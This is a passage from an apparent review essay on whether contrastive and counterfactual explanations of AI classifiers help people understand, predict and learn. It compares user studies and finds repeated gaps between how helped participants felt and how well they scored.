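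Participants also chose between combinations of two explanations, and they chose near misses more often than far misses when the other explanation was the same. For arches, a positive example with a near miss made up 27% of the choices, and a positive example with a far miss made up 21%. A rule with a near miss made up 14%, and a rule with a far miss 8%. The family task had the same order in both comparisons. With toy blocks, people chose a positive example with a far miss more often than a rule with a near miss because they cared more about seeing an arch than about how near the counterexample was.

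Most participants presumably knew what a grandfather was, so they were judging what would help somebody else, and nobody took a test afterwards. The rule also gave no scores, because a structure either satisfied it or didn't. "Near" referred to how much of the example had to change. These results support using close comparisons to teach where a definition ends, but they don't cover cases where a classifier was unsure.

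### Fewer differences to list

A close comparison should also keep the explanation short. *Explaining with Attribute-based and Relational Near Misses* (Finzel, Kuhn and colleagues, 2023) tested this on video recordings of faces showing pain or disgust, two expressions that are easy to confuse. Coders had broken each recording down into movements, such as lowering the brows or closing the eyes. For each pain recording, the program found the most and least similar disgust recordings and listed the differences.

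When the program used only the movements that mattered to its learned rules, the explanations listed an average of 4.52 differences for the most similar recordings and 6.72 for the least similar. Much of this gap follows from how the program measured similarity. It used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features two recordings share by the number found in either, so recordings with a high score have relatively few differences to list.

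Finzel and colleagues write that near misses gave shorter explanations in every setting, but in one of their comparisons the near misses produced 69.76 differences and the far misses 57.49. That comparison used all the timing relations between movements and a different similarity measure, the overlap coefficient, which divides the number of shared features by the size of the smaller set. The measure may be responsible, because it can rate two examples as near even when they differ in many features. If one recording has five features and another has the same five plus 45 more, the overlap coefficient is a perfect 1, while the Jaccard index is 0.1.

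Whether a near miss exists also depends on how the program describes the faces. Recordings of pain and disgust had plenty in common when described by facial movements. But when the learned rules used timing, such as whether the brows were still lowering as the eyes closed, the rules for pain and disgust shared no features, and the program could find no near misses.

In this work, the researchers did not test the explanations with people, but they planned experiments on teaching with them. A shorter list is not necessarily a better explanation, and Ahn and Alikhani's participants mostly preferred the complete list. But someone who has to tell pain from disgust at a bedside might well prefer four differences to seven.

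### Minimal changes and typical examples

Near misses of this kind are real cases, which limits how near they can be. A computed counterfactual can be nearer, because the search for it can stop at the first point where the label changes. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) asked whether people would make such small changes themselves.

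Delaney and colleagues gave 42 computer science students 50 handwritten digits that a neural network had misread. For each digit, participants saw the network's answer and the correct label, then drew or erased parts of the image to help the network label it correctly. Half of the participants were told to make the smallest changes needed. The researchers compared the edited images with counterfactuals from four algorithms.

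People changed the images more than three of the algorithms did. The fourth algorithm, which redraws the whole image with a generative model, made changes as large as people's or larger, depending on the measure. Participants who had to keep their changes small made smaller ones, but still changed more than the algorithms that aim for minimal edits. The network also assigned the intended label to the human versions with much higher confidence. On a test that repeatedly switches off random parts of the network, the average probability of that label was 0.94 for the human versions and between 0.33 and 0.66 for the algorithms' versions.

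The difference is clearest in a pilot study in which five people edited 30 quick sketches. The network had mistaken one sketch of a helicopter for a mushroom. People added rotor blades, while the minimal-change algorithms made barely noticeable changes to a few pixels. Both changes are meant to explain why the network chose "mushroom" rather than "helicopter", but only the rotor blades give an explanation that a person could put into words.

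To compare people with algorithms, Delaney and colleagues averaged all the participants' versions of each image. Averaging cancels individual oddities, so it may have made the human versions look more typical than they were. But it can't have made the changes larger, because an average image is never further from the original than the individual images are on average.

The paper concludes that people prefer counterfactuals that resemble typical members of the other class. That goes beyond the evidence, because participants produced counterfactuals and never chose between finished ones. Their task also encouraged large changes. Someone who wants to help a program recognise a badly written 5 has good reason to draw a clear 5 rather than stop at the first stroke that might be enough. The editing tool apparently showed no running score either, so participants couldn't tell when they had reached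 the boundary. The large changes they made don't show that people couldn't learn from smaller ones.

Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, compared small changes with realistic ones in a game, and the small changes did better. Players chose how many leaves of five plants to feed a pack of aliens, and the pack grew or shrank according to a hidden rule. After every second round, players saw which meals would have given better results. One group saw the better meals that were closest to what they had chosen. The other saw "plausible" ones, which had to come from the model's training data and were often further from the player's choice.

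Players who saw the closest meals ended up with larger packs than those who saw the plausible meals. Kuhl and colleagues had expected the plausible meals to teach players more, because they showed what the data were like. The difference was statistically significant in the last two of the 12 rounds, but not over the whole game. The analysis covered 74 of the 100 people recruited, after the researchers removed those who failed checks on attention and response patterns.

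The closest meals may have begun to help before the difference appeared, because each round multiplied the pack by a growth rate and small advantages built up. A growth rate 10% higher in every round would make a pack about three times as large after 12 rounds. Players could also copy the suggested meals without understanding them, and there are signs that some of the advantage came from good moves more than from good explanations. When asked which plants mattered, players who had seen the closest meals judged 2.85 of the five correctly, and those who had seen the plausible meals judged 3.21 correctly. Only the second score was significantly better than chance. The two groups did not differ significantly, so this measure gives no evidence that the closest meals taught players more.

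Players did not notice any advantage either. On a five-point scale, those who saw the closest meals rated the helpfulness of the feedback 3.70 and the others rated it 3.64, so a survey alone would have missed the difference in performance. The model predicted a growth rate, not a class, so there was no class boundary, and "closest" meant closest to the player's own meal.

### Computed distance and human ratings

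If people valued nearness in general, a counterfactual's distance from the original case should predict how highly they rate it. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 167 participants and 85 counterfactuals. The classifiers predicted whether mushrooms were poisonous, whether patients had heart disease, and which of seven obesity levels a person belonged to. Participants rated whether the prediction seemed accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The researchers averaged the five ratings into one score and compared it with seven computed measures.

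Three of these measures concern nearness. "Proximity" is the distance between the original case and the counterfactual. "Closeness" is the average distance between the counterfactual and the five most similar training cases, so it measures how realistic the counterfactual is. The "trust score" is the counterfactual's distance to the nearest other class divided by its distance to its own class. It is about 1 for a counterfactual midway between two classes and rises as the counterfactual moves deeper into the new class.

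Across all 85 explanations, proximity and closeness barely correlated with the combined rating (below 0.1 in absolute value). The trust score correlated at 0.31, which accounts for about 9% of the variation. Results were inconsistent across datasets. For mushrooms, proximity, closeness and two other measures correlated negatively with several of the ratings (−0.38 to −0.64). For obesity, the trust score and two other measures correlated positively (0.37 to 0.52). For heart disease, no correlation was significant.

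The direction of these correlations is uncertain, so their size is safer to rely on. Liedeker and colleagues read the mushroom results as a preference for fewer and smaller changes. But their rating scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and the paper doesn't mention reversing it. The published averages are around 2, which suggests that low numbers are favourable, since otherwise participants would have found most of the explanations poor. If the correlations used the same numbers, a negative one means that people gave better ratings to larger changes, and the positive one for the trust score means that they gave worse ratings to counterfactuals deep inside the new class.

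Combining the measures didn't solve the problem. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 possible combinations with five kinds of statistical model. One kind often failed to produce a usable result, and the other four were less accurate on average than guessing the mean rating for every explanation. The most successful kind, random forests, did slightly better than that guess when predicting satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, but accounted for little of the variation. With only 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, though, the study could reliably detect only strong relationships. Individual participants also agreed little about which explanations were good, which limits how well any formula could predict the ratings. All the counterfactuals came from a single method that searches near typical members of the target class, so the set probably contained few of the barely changed cases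 that people might find pointless.

Proximity also gives an indirect check on whether people value explanations more for borderline cases, because a case near the boundary usually has a counterfactual nearby. If people rated explanations of borderline cases much higher, ratings should have correlated at least somewhat with proximity. The correlation was nearly zero across the three datasets, which is weak evidence against a strong general effect, though opposite relationships could also have cancelled out.

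### When a near comparison is likely to help

The results from the game and the handwritten digits may disagree because the kinds of data differ. A plant has a whole number of leaves, so a player can see and act on even the smallest change. The same is true of a grandparent's sex or a gap between two toy blocks. In an image, the smallest change that flips a label may be a few grey pixels, which mean nothing to a person. Nearness should therefore help when people can see and name the smallest change. A measured bill length falls in between, because users understand it but can't see a difference of two hundredths of the scale.

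The most useful comparison also depends on the task. Players who wanted a larger pack could use a small change to their last meal. Students who wanted a program to recognise a 5 had reason to go well past the boundary. People who were explaining a concept chose a rule or a positive example first, and valued the near miss for showing what fell outside the concept. A birdwatcher who wants to learn how the two species differ may learn most from a typical downy. But if she wants to know why the app classified this photograph as a hairy, she needs to see what would have changed the classification, even if the result is an odd-looking downy.

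The studies also measured outcomes too different for a simple count of results for and against. Rabold and colleagues measured preference, Finzel and colleagues measured length, and Delaney and colleagues measured what people produce. Only Kuhl and colleagues tested how well people performed after seeing nearer or more distant comparisons, and their participants' ratings would not have predicted the result.

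A comparison can sometimes be both near and typical, and the woodpecker formula suggests that this is easiest for borderline cases. The nearest bird that the app rates 90% likely to be a downy is about 0.22 away from the borderline woodpecker and 0.63 away from the clear one. The borderline bird can therefore be compared with one that closely resembles it but is not itself a marginal downy. For the clear bird, a designer has to give up more of one quality to get the other. This is a better reason to favour contrast near the boundary than that a tiny change can flip the label there, because counterfactuals that rely on such changes are fragile.

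None of these experiments varied both how close the case was to the boundary and how close the comparison was. Le and colleagues had cases of varying confidence, but their altered examples stayed in the same class. Rabold and colleagues varied the distance of the counterexample, but their rule had no degrees of confidence. An experiment that varied both could show people borderline and clear photographs of woodpeckers, each with a near downy, a typical downy or no comparison. It would also record which species people had expected, ask how useful they found the explanation, and have them predict the app's labels for new photographs. If contrast is especially suited to close calls, adding a downy should improve predictions more after borderline photographs than after clear ones. An equal improvement after both would be a good reason to show comparisons, but not to reserve them for borderline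 cases.

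## Tests of whether people can predict the classifier, and whether feeling helped matches the score

Researchers usually test whether people understand a classifier by asking them to predict its decisions, a method called forward simulation. Participants study some of the classifier's decisions, with or without explanations, and then say which class it will choose for new cases. If people who read explanations predict more labels correctly than people who saw the same decisions without them, they have learned something about the classifier that applies to new cases.

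The correct answer is whatever the classifier outputs, even when the classifier is wrong. If the woodpecker app labels every bird in the snow "hairy", a participant earns a point by answering "hairy" for a downy in the snow. But an expert birdwatcher could score well without knowing anything about the app. If she and the app both identify 99% of birds correctly, she can predict nearly all its labels by naming the birds herself. A study therefore needs a group without explanations, to measure how well people can predict the labels from what they already know.

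The score also depends on which cases the test includes. Suppose a user of the invented woodpecker classifier thinks it answers "hairy" whenever the bill is longer than half the scale, without noticing that body size also matters. If the test birds' bills and sizes are spread evenly over their scales, she will predict 90% of the labels correctly. Among birds with a margin below 1, for which the classifier gives its own label a probability of less than 73%, she will get only 62.5% right. On a test of mostly clear cases, she would score almost as well as someone who knew the whole formula. If a contrastive explanation taught her about body size, her predictions would improve mainly for borderline birds, and an average over all birds could hide the improvement.

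People can also make the right prediction for the wrong reason. Someone who thinks the app goes by size alone will correctly predict "hairy" for a large bird with a long bill. Some researchers therefore also ask participants which feature decided the outcome, or what change would have reversed it.

### "Why" and "why not"

In 2009, Lim, Dey and Avrahami tested explanations of a decision tree that answered four questions: "why?", "why not?", "how to?" and "what if?". According to Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, the "why" explanations produced the best understanding. This is some evidence against the idea that people understand a system best through contrast.

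A possible reason is that a contrastive explanation leaves out information that people need for predictions. Suppose a phone silences itself only when its owner is at the office and has a meeting in her calendar. The answer to "why did it go silent?" gives both conditions, so she can predict that it will go silent whenever both hold. The answer to "why didn't it ring?" might mention only the meeting, because the phone would have rung at the office without one. She wouldn't learn from this that her location matters, so she couldn't predict what the phone will do during a meeting in a café.

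Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, compared one-sentence explanations that were either one-sided or contrastive. Their 127 participants used a simulated app that estimated whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving, based on how much the person had drunk and over how long, their weight and gender, and whether their stomach was full. One group read causal explanations, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units". Another read counterfactuals, such as that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units rather than 4. A control group read only that John was over the limit.

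Participants first predicted the app's answer for 40 people, and after each prediction they saw the correct answer and the explanation. They then made 40 more predictions without seeing either. Over both phases, the counterfactual group got 63.6% right, the causal group 61.4% and the control group 59.0%. Only the difference between the counterfactual and control groups was statistically significant. Counterfactuals helped a little, but the study doesn't show that they helped more than the one-sided causal explanations.

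The ratings differed more clearly. On a satisfaction scale with a maximum of 40, counterfactuals averaged 27.8 and causal explanations 22.8, and the gap in trust was similar. But the control group averaged 25.9 for satisfaction, not significantly different from either. As with Winikoff's software agents, contrastive explanations may have scored higher partly because participants disliked the alternative. A causal explanation such as "Because he drank 4 units" adds little to what participants could read in the table of John's details.

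Accuracy depended more on the type of feature than on the explanation. Whichever explanation they had read, participants improved from the first phase to the second on questions about gender and a full stomach, but not on those about drinks, weight or time. With a numerical feature, people must learn where the threshold is and how it moves when other features change, whereas a feature with two values has no threshold. For example, someone told that John would have been under the limit with three drinks learns little about the threshold for a lighter woman who drank for longer.

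Warren and colleagues used only cases in which changing one feature could reverse the app's answer. This excluded people so far over or under the limit that no single change would matter, so the study probably had more close calls than an ordinary set of drivers would. Even so, the advantage of counterfactuals over causal explanations was too small to detect. The study had no comparison set of clear cases, so it can't show whether that advantage grows or shrinks near the boundary.

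### Matching heatmaps to similar classes

The largest advantage for contrastive explanations comes from a test with images. *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) explains all of a classifier's leading classes instead of only the top one. In its running example, the classifier gives a picture of several instruments a probability of 84% for "cello", 8% for "acoustic guitar", 4% for "banjo", 2% for "violin" and 1% for "electric guitar". "Cello" and "violin" are competing labels for one object, and the other three are competing labels for another.

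The method first groups classes that often appear together among the classifier's top answers. It then makes a heatmap for each group and contrasts each class with the others in its group by subtracting their heatmaps. The result marks the bottom of the instrument's body as evidence for "cello" over "violin", and the middle of the strings as evidence for "violin" over "cello".

This example supports Buçinca and colleagues' doubts about using the runner-up as the foil, because the runner-up, "acoustic guitar", refers to a different object. The example is also not a borderline case, because "cello" is 82 percentage points ahead of "violin", even though cellos and violins are easy to confuse.

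Xie and colleagues tested the heatmaps on 60 postgraduates taking a machine-learning course and 60 first-year undergraduates who had never trained such models. Participants saw an image, two easily confused labels and a heatmap for each label, and had to match the heatmaps to the labels. In one item, the labels were "ambulance" and "police van", and only one of the contrastive heatmaps highlighted a red cross. Each participant saw only one of three kinds of heatmap and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

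| | Separate heatmap for each class | Each class against all other leading classes | Each class against similar ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches: postgraduates | 45% | 57% | 83% |
| Correct matches: first-years | 40% | 51% | 75% |
| Confidence: postgraduates | 1.6 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| Confidence: first-years | 1.4 | 2.8 | 3.4 |

With two heatmaps and two labels, guessing gives 50%, so the separate heatmaps didn't help. Contrasting similar classes worked much better than contrasting each class with all the others, which suggests that the choice of foil matters. However, the second method also combined its heatmaps differently, which may account for some of the gap.

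Xie and colleagues call their study forward simulation, but participants received the labels and did not have to predict any. The task measures whether people can tell two explanations apart, and subtracting one heatmap from another is designed to make them different. Anyone who knows that ambulances carry red crosses could match that pair without learning anything about the classifier. The result shows that contrastive heatmaps communicate a distinction well. A stronger test would be to show participants a new van with its red cross painted over and ask them to predict the classifier's label.

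Another image study, which included a simple comparison group, found less benefit. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) asked 240 participants which attributes of artificial images a classifier relied on. Counterfactuals did not significantly outperform a display of images with the classifier's outputs, though participants identified some attributes more accurately with counterfactuals.

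### One point or an interval

An ordinary counterfactual is a single point on the other side of the boundary. For the clear woodpecker, with a bill of 0.8 and a body size of 0.9, it might be the same bird with a bill of 0.33. An interval counterfactual gives a range for each feature, and every combination of values within those ranges belongs to the other class. For the same woodpecker, the ranges might be 0.23 to 0.33 for the bill and 0.8 to 0.9 for body size, and any bird within both would be a downy.

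From the single point alone, a user cannot tell how the classifier would label a bird with a bill of 0.28, unless they know that a shorter bill always favours "downy" in the woodpecker formula. Many classifiers can switch back and forth between labels as a feature increases, and for these a single point is evidence about that point only. The interval rules out any such switch within its range. It also shows that the label does not depend on one exact value, which a user might otherwise suspect when an explanation cites a bill of exactly 0.33.

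A user could wrongly conclude from the interval that a bird with a bill of 0.15 is not a downy, because 0.15 lies outside it. The interval also covers only 1% of the possible combinations of bill and body size, and would cover a much smaller share with more features. It does not show how the limit for one feature depends on the other.

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, compared the two formats in an online experiment with 236 people. Their AI predicted Dutch house prices from ten features, so it was not a classifier. Two groups saw counterfactuals describing the changes that would lower the predicted price by €50,000, one as single values and the other as ranges covering 10% of each feature's scale. A third group saw feature attributions, and a fourth saw no explanations.

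For the first 20 houses, participants saw the AI's price and, in some groups, an explanation for it, and then estimated the true price. Those who saw intervals estimated it significantly more accurately than those who saw no explanation. The estimated improvement from single points was about three-quarters as large and was not statistically significant (p = 0.079). The groups that saw explanations did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that intervals work better than points.

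Röber and colleagues take this result as evidence that participants understood the model better. But the AI's price was on the screen, so participants could also have improved by keeping their estimates close to it. In the last part of the experiment, participants chose whether to let the AI estimate a price or to do it themselves. The interval group chose the AI more often than the control group, except when three of the ten features were hidden. Participants' estimates also tended to be less accurate than the AI's, so relying on the AI more could by itself have brought them closer to the true prices.

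The middle part of the experiment was closest to a standard prediction test. Participants predicted the AI's prices for 20 new houses without seeing any explanations. No group did significantly better than any other. This is consistent with the limits of interval explanations, because a new house will rarely fall within the ranges that an earlier explanation covered.

Even a single counterfactual can help people locate a classifier's boundary. In *Are Contrastive Explanations Useful?* (Forrest, Sripada and colleagues, 2021), people were asked to edit rejected loan applications so that they would be accepted but stay close to the boundary. People shown counterfactuals got applications accepted no more often (59–67%) than people given no explanation (67%), but their edits ended closer to the boundary.

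### Control over the explanations

If one counterfactual teaches too little, users could generate more and test their own ideas. In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026) examined this with 64 students in Karlsruhe. Earlier comparisons of interactive and static explanations had often given the interactive group more information, so it was hard to tell whether control or the extra information had helped. In this study, all participants could request as many sets of ten counterfactuals as they liked.

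One group used fixed settings. Another had sliders for making a feature more or less likely to change, or for excluding it. For the third group, the program moved the sliders at random. Participants had 30 minutes to explore ten cases with features named only A to F, so they couldn't use everyday knowledge. A, B and C determined the class, F, while D and E were related to each other but had no effect on it.

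Afterwards, participants said which features mattered, predicted the classes of new cases, and chose the change most likely to reverse a classification. The groups with fixed and random settings both averaged 7.7 out of 10, and the group with sliders averaged 7.4. These differences were not significant. With about 21 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate effect, but there is no sign that control over the settings helped. The slider group selected cases and requested counterfactuals about twice as often as the fixed group but did not score higher.

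Although the groups had similar knowledge of the algorithm, their impressions were quite different. On a seven-point scale, the fixed group rated their understanding of the algorithm 4.3 and the slider group 3.1. The slider group also reported more frustration and more mental effort. All three groups received counterfactuals, so the study doesn't show how much the explanations contributed to their scores.

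### Feeling and score in the same study

van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, found a similar gap between contrastive explanations and none. Their 45 participants imagined having diabetes and using a system that advised a higher or lower insulin dose than usual. The advice depended on factors such as exercise, sleep and temperature. One group read contrastive rules, which gave the conditions for the system's advice and for the alternative. Another read about two similar past situations, one in which the advice had been correct and one in which the alternative had been. A third group received only the advice.

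After 18 situations, participants predicted the advice for 30 new ones and named the deciding factor in each. Those who had read rules named the right factor more often than the other two groups, but the groups did not differ significantly in how accurately they predicted the advice (p = 0.264). The system followed fairly intuitive rules, such as a lower dose before exercise, so explanations may have had little to add. Even without explanations, participants named the right factor nearly 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

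The people who read rules also felt that they understood the system better than those who received no explanation, and they were in fact better at finding the deciding factor. But across all participants, felt understanding had almost no correlation with predicting the advice (−0.007) and no significant correlation with naming the factor (0.19). With a sample of 45, the true correlation with predicting the advice could be anywhere between about −0.3 and 0.3. A strong link between feeling and score is therefore unlikely, but a weak one is possible.

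In a second experiment, van der Waa and colleagues gave 45 other people advice that was wrong a third of the time. Participants learned whether each of their first 18 decisions was right, and then made 30 more. Both groups with explanations followed the advice more often than the group without, including when it was wrong, but did not make significantly more correct decisions. How well participants thought they could tell good advice from bad was not significantly related to how many correct decisions they made (a correlation of 0.15).

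The greater willingness to follow advice fits the idea that people are readier to act when they feel they understand, as the correlation in Maruf and colleagues' study suggested. But every explanation in van der Waa and colleagues' experiments was contrastive, so the results don't show whether the contrast persuaded people or whether any reason would have.

*An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024) gives the clearest case of a well-liked explanation that made people worse at prediction. Its classifiers label texts as written by a person or by a language model. The 36 participants, all with a background in computer science, first looked at some decisions without explanations and predicted the labels of new texts. They then saw explanations of those decisions and predicted the labels of the new texts again.

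Each participant saw explanations from one of three methods. LIME lists the ten words it estimates had the most influence, SHAP scores every word, and Anchor gives a rule, such as "if a text contains 'delve', the detector will probably answer 'machine'." Participants rated from 1 to 5 whether they could understand from the explanation why the detector made its decision.

| | Correct before explanations | Correct after explanations | Could understand why |
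|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 74.1% | 64.4% | 3.60 |
| SHAP | 75.5% | 77.8% | 3.06 |
| Anchor | 69.4% | 69.9% | 2.57 |

LIME also received the highest ratings for showing how the detector works and for helping with the next predictions, even though it helped people least and was the only method after which their predictions got significantly worse. Anchor was rated lowest but came second in the change in accuracy, so the ratings were not simply the reverse of the results. About a dozen people saw each method, so a few who misread LIME's lists could account for much of the drop in accuracy.

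LIME may have misled people because its lists were often wrong. Schoenegger and colleagues built documents from both human-written and machine-written sentences, then checked whether the word each method ranked highest came from the kind of text the detector had predicted. The top word did for 69% of the documents with SHAP, 55% with LIME and 57% with random scores. Participants may have liked LIME because a list of ten words is easier to read than a score for every word, but they could learn little about the detector from words that had not influenced it.

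None of the three methods answers a contrastive question, which would require naming a foil and showing what separates it from the fact. The study's "contrastivity" score is an automated check that involves no participants. The researchers replaced the end of a text with a new ending written by a language model, removing more of the text each time until the detector changed its label. They then checked whether the explanation of the new label gave more weight to the new ending than to the old one, and more than to the unchanged beginning.

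SHAP passed these two checks for 80% and 77% of the texts, LIME for 60% and 59%, and Anchor for 51% and 29%. The score measures whether a method's explanations change in the right place when the label changes. This property is useful in a one-sided explanation, but a high score doesn't show that people understand a detector better when they see a contrast.

People can also misread counterfactuals. In a study by Xuan and colleagues, 53% of the 200 participants correctly judged a statement about what a counterfactual showed, and only 39% recognised that it did not show how important the features were.

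### Why feeling and score diverge

Ratings and test scores differ partly because they are about different cases. A person who reads that John would have been under the limit after three drinks may be right to feel she understands John's result, but the test questions are about other people, with different weights and drinking times. Contrastive explanations widen this gap because they are tailored to one comparison and leave out whatever its two sides have in common. When an explanation settles the question someone asked, she also has less reason to notice what it doesn't cover.

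Questionnaires that ask about the whole system make the problem worse. Participants in the Karlsruhe study rated whether they understood how "the application's algorithm" worked after seeing changes to ten cases. Kölmel and colleagues connect their results with the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand complex mechanisms. The group with fixed settings may have felt confident because nothing prompted them to test their ideas, whereas people with sliders had to decide what to change next and could see when the result surprised them.

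The slider group felt they understood the least but scored about the same as the others, perhaps because the sliders annoyed them. If people judge their understanding partly by how easy the task felt, an awkward interface will lower their ratings even when they have learned as much as everyone else. Removing the sliders could then raise ratings of understanding without helping people learn more.

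An explanation that is easy to understand can also hide errors. A short list of familiar words can seem to explain a classification whether or not those words influenced the classifier. Readers who know the subject might notice an implausible explanation, but few people know which words distinguish machine-written text, so Schoenegger and colleagues' participants had little to check LIME's lists against.

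Some of the divergence between feeling helped and scoring well may come from the tests. If people can answer most of the questions with common sense, those who learned from an explanation will score about the same as those who didn't, and ratings can't correlate strongly with scores that hardly vary. In van der Waa and colleagues' experiment, people who read contrastive rules had learned which factor was decisive, but a test that measured only predictions would have missed this. People are sometimes right to feel they have learned something even when their prediction score doesn't improve.

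In Xie and colleagues' study, the groups that matched more heatmaps correctly were also more confident. Participants rated their confidence in particular answers while looking at the heatmaps, and could see whether two heatmaps were nearly identical. People have much less evidence to judge by when they are asked a general question about their understanding.

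## Experiments on decisions and learning

A classifier can be useful to people who could never predict its outputs. A birdwatcher benefits from an identification app if she identifies more birds correctly with it than without it, and also if it teaches her to identify them by herself. If she copies every label, she will get most birds right but may learn nothing.

### Predicting the user's answer

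Buçinca and colleagues tested both outcomes by having participants read about a fictional person and choose the most suitable of seven exercises. Natalie, for example, is 62, retired and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she likes exercising indoors and in groups. The AI recommends pilates. To explain why, the system works out a foil and an explanation in four steps.

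1. *The AI's choice.* A formula scores each exercise by how well it matches the person's fitness, goals and preferences. The weights in the formula come from an exercise expert's choices for 12 fictional people.
2. *The likely human choice.* A second formula has the same form, but its weights come from 100 choices by 20 laypeople. The exercise it scores highest, leaving out the AI's choice, becomes the foil. For Natalie, this is resistance training.
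3. *The difference.* For each feature, the system multiplies the expert's weight by the difference in how well the two exercises match the person:

   advantage of the fact = weight × (match of the fact − match of the foil)

A positive result favours the AI's choice and a negative one favours the foil. Features with a result of zero are left out.
4. *The wording.* The language model GPT-4 turns the remaining features into a short text. For Natalie, it writes that although resistance training may build more muscle, pilates does more for flexibility.

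The screen presents the foil as what "many people would choose". The one-sided explanation for Natalie says that pilates suits her fitness, her goals and her liking for indoor group exercise, and doesn't mention resistance training.

The foil is the wrong answer that the lay formula rates most likely, which is not always the answer it predicts a person would give. In a check on 50 new fictional people, the lay formula agreed with the expert formula 60% of the time, and in such cases the system uses the lay formula's second choice. This suits teaching, since a person who would have answered correctly has no mistake to explain. But individual laypeople got only about 30% of such questions right. The lay formula did better than the people it was based on, probably because their individual errors partly cancelled out, so it can miss the mistake a particular person would make.

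### What people learned

In the experiment, 628 participants answered five questions without help, then 14 with the help assigned to their group, then five more without help. The last five measured what they had learned, and the scores below are adjusted for how well they did on the first five.

| Group | Help during the 14 questions | Later unaided score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | None | 32% |
| One-sided | The AI's choice and the reasons for it | 39% |
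| Random foil | The AI's choice compared with a random exercise | 41% |
| Own choice as foil | After choosing, the AI's choice compared with theirs | 43% |
| Predicted foil | The AI's choice compared with the likely wrong answer | 47% |

People who saw predicted foils learned significantly more than those who saw one-sided explanations (p = 0.02). This is some of the best evidence that contrast can benefit people and not just please them. But the gain was modest, at eight percentage points, or less than half a question on a five-question test. Participants took the test straight after the training, so the experiment doesn't show how long the gain lasts.

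Contrastive explanations didn't reliably do better than one-sided ones when the foil was the participant's own choice. This is surprising, because that foil is certain to be what the person had in mind. One possible reason is that participants who chose the same exercise as the AI saw a one-sided explanation, since there was no disagreement to explain, while the predicted-foil group always saw a comparison. People without AI help found the right exercise about three times in ten, so such agreement must have been fairly common. But the difference between the own-choice and predicted-foil groups may be due to chance.

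Random foils also scored only two points higher than one-sided explanations, which helps to rule out the possibility that the contrastive explanations did better simply because they may have contained better information. For all the contrastive explanations, including those with random foils, GPT-4 received a list of the features on which the expert's formula favoured each exercise. For the one-sided explanations, it received only the AI's choice. A sensible foil apparently made the difference, although the gap between predicted and random foils was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

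Contrastive explanations did not make people better at the task while they had the AI's help. Participants chose correctly 56% of the time with predicted foils, 57% with their own choice as the foil and 58% with one-sided explanations, but the differences were not significant. The AI was right on ten of the 14 questions, so participants who copied every suggestion would have scored 71%.

The benefit for learning also varied between participants. In the predicted-foil group, people who scored high on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking got 52% on the later questions, and the others got 42%. With one-sided explanations, the scores were 40% and 38%. A comparison may help most when the reader is willing to take the other option seriously. How competent participants felt was unrelated to how much they had learned, and feelings were also a poor guide to results in the tests of understanding.

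### When the runner-up is the wrong foil

To check their doubts about using the model's runner-up as the foil, Buçinca and colleagues generated foils for 1,000 fictional people with both that method and their own. Their predicted foil matched the expert formula's runner-up 63% of the time. Chance would give about 17% with six exercises to choose from, so the runner-up is a fairly good guess, but it is wrong in more than a third of cases. However, this compares the two formulas with each other, not with what participants actually thought.

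With two classes, the runner-up and the user's alternative must coincide. With more, a simple calculation shows when they will. Suppose a birdwatcher sees the same evidence as the app but is less consistent, so that she picks each species with the probability the app gives it. If she disagrees with the app's label, the probability that she has the runner-up in mind is:

e^(runner-up's score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all classes except the top one

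The top class's score doesn't appear in this formula. In the earlier example, the app scores a bird 4.15 for "hairy", 4.05 for "sapsucker" and 3.95 for "downy". The birdwatcher will disagree with the label 63% of the time, but when she does, there is only a 52% chance that she is thinking of the sapsucker. If the hairy score were three points higher, she would disagree only 8% of the time, but that chance would still be 52%. The chance rises to 95% if the downy score falls by 2.9 points instead, because the sapsucker is then the only serious rival.

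A borderline case therefore makes it more likely that the user has another class in mind, and so that a comparison is relevant. But the runner-up is the right comparison only if it is also well ahead of the third class. This partly supports the assumption that a user's alternative lies just across the nearest boundary. The assumption works when a bird could be either of two similar woodpeckers, but not when it could be any of five similar sparrows.

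The calculation also assumes that users and the model make the same kinds of judgement, which is often false. The lay formula was less likely than the expert's to choose boxing or aerobics, even for people they suited. If boxing is the runner-up, few users will wonder about it, however close its score. An option that never occurred to listeners is a poor foil, because they mostly infer the foil from what they think could have happened.

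The experiment had no group that saw the runner-up as the foil, so it doesn't show that predicting the user's answer is worth the extra effort. A rough estimate suggests that the advantage over using the runner-up would be small. If learning depended only on how often the foil matched the predicted one, the score would have been about 44% with runner-up foils, compared with 47% with predicted foils and 41% with random ones. An experiment of this size would probably fail to detect a three-point difference. Formulas fitted to individual users might do better, as Buçinca and colleagues suggest, since the laypeople's choices varied a good deal.

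### Telling emotions apart

Some classes are hard to tell apart because people lack words for the difference. Zhang and Lim (2022), in *Towards Relatable Explainable AI with the Perceptual Process*, studied this with recordings of actors reading neutral sentences, such as "kids are talking by the door", in eight emotional tones. Some of the tones were close, such as neutral and calm. Participants listened to a clip and divided their confidence among the eight labels. They were right about half the time on their own in practice trials.

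Each participant had one of five kinds of help:

- no explanation;
- a coloured bar marking the moments that counted towards one emotion but not another;
- recordings of the same actor saying the same words with a different emotion;
- those recordings with a list of cues, stating for example whether the clip was louder, shriller or faster than the comparison;
- all of these together.

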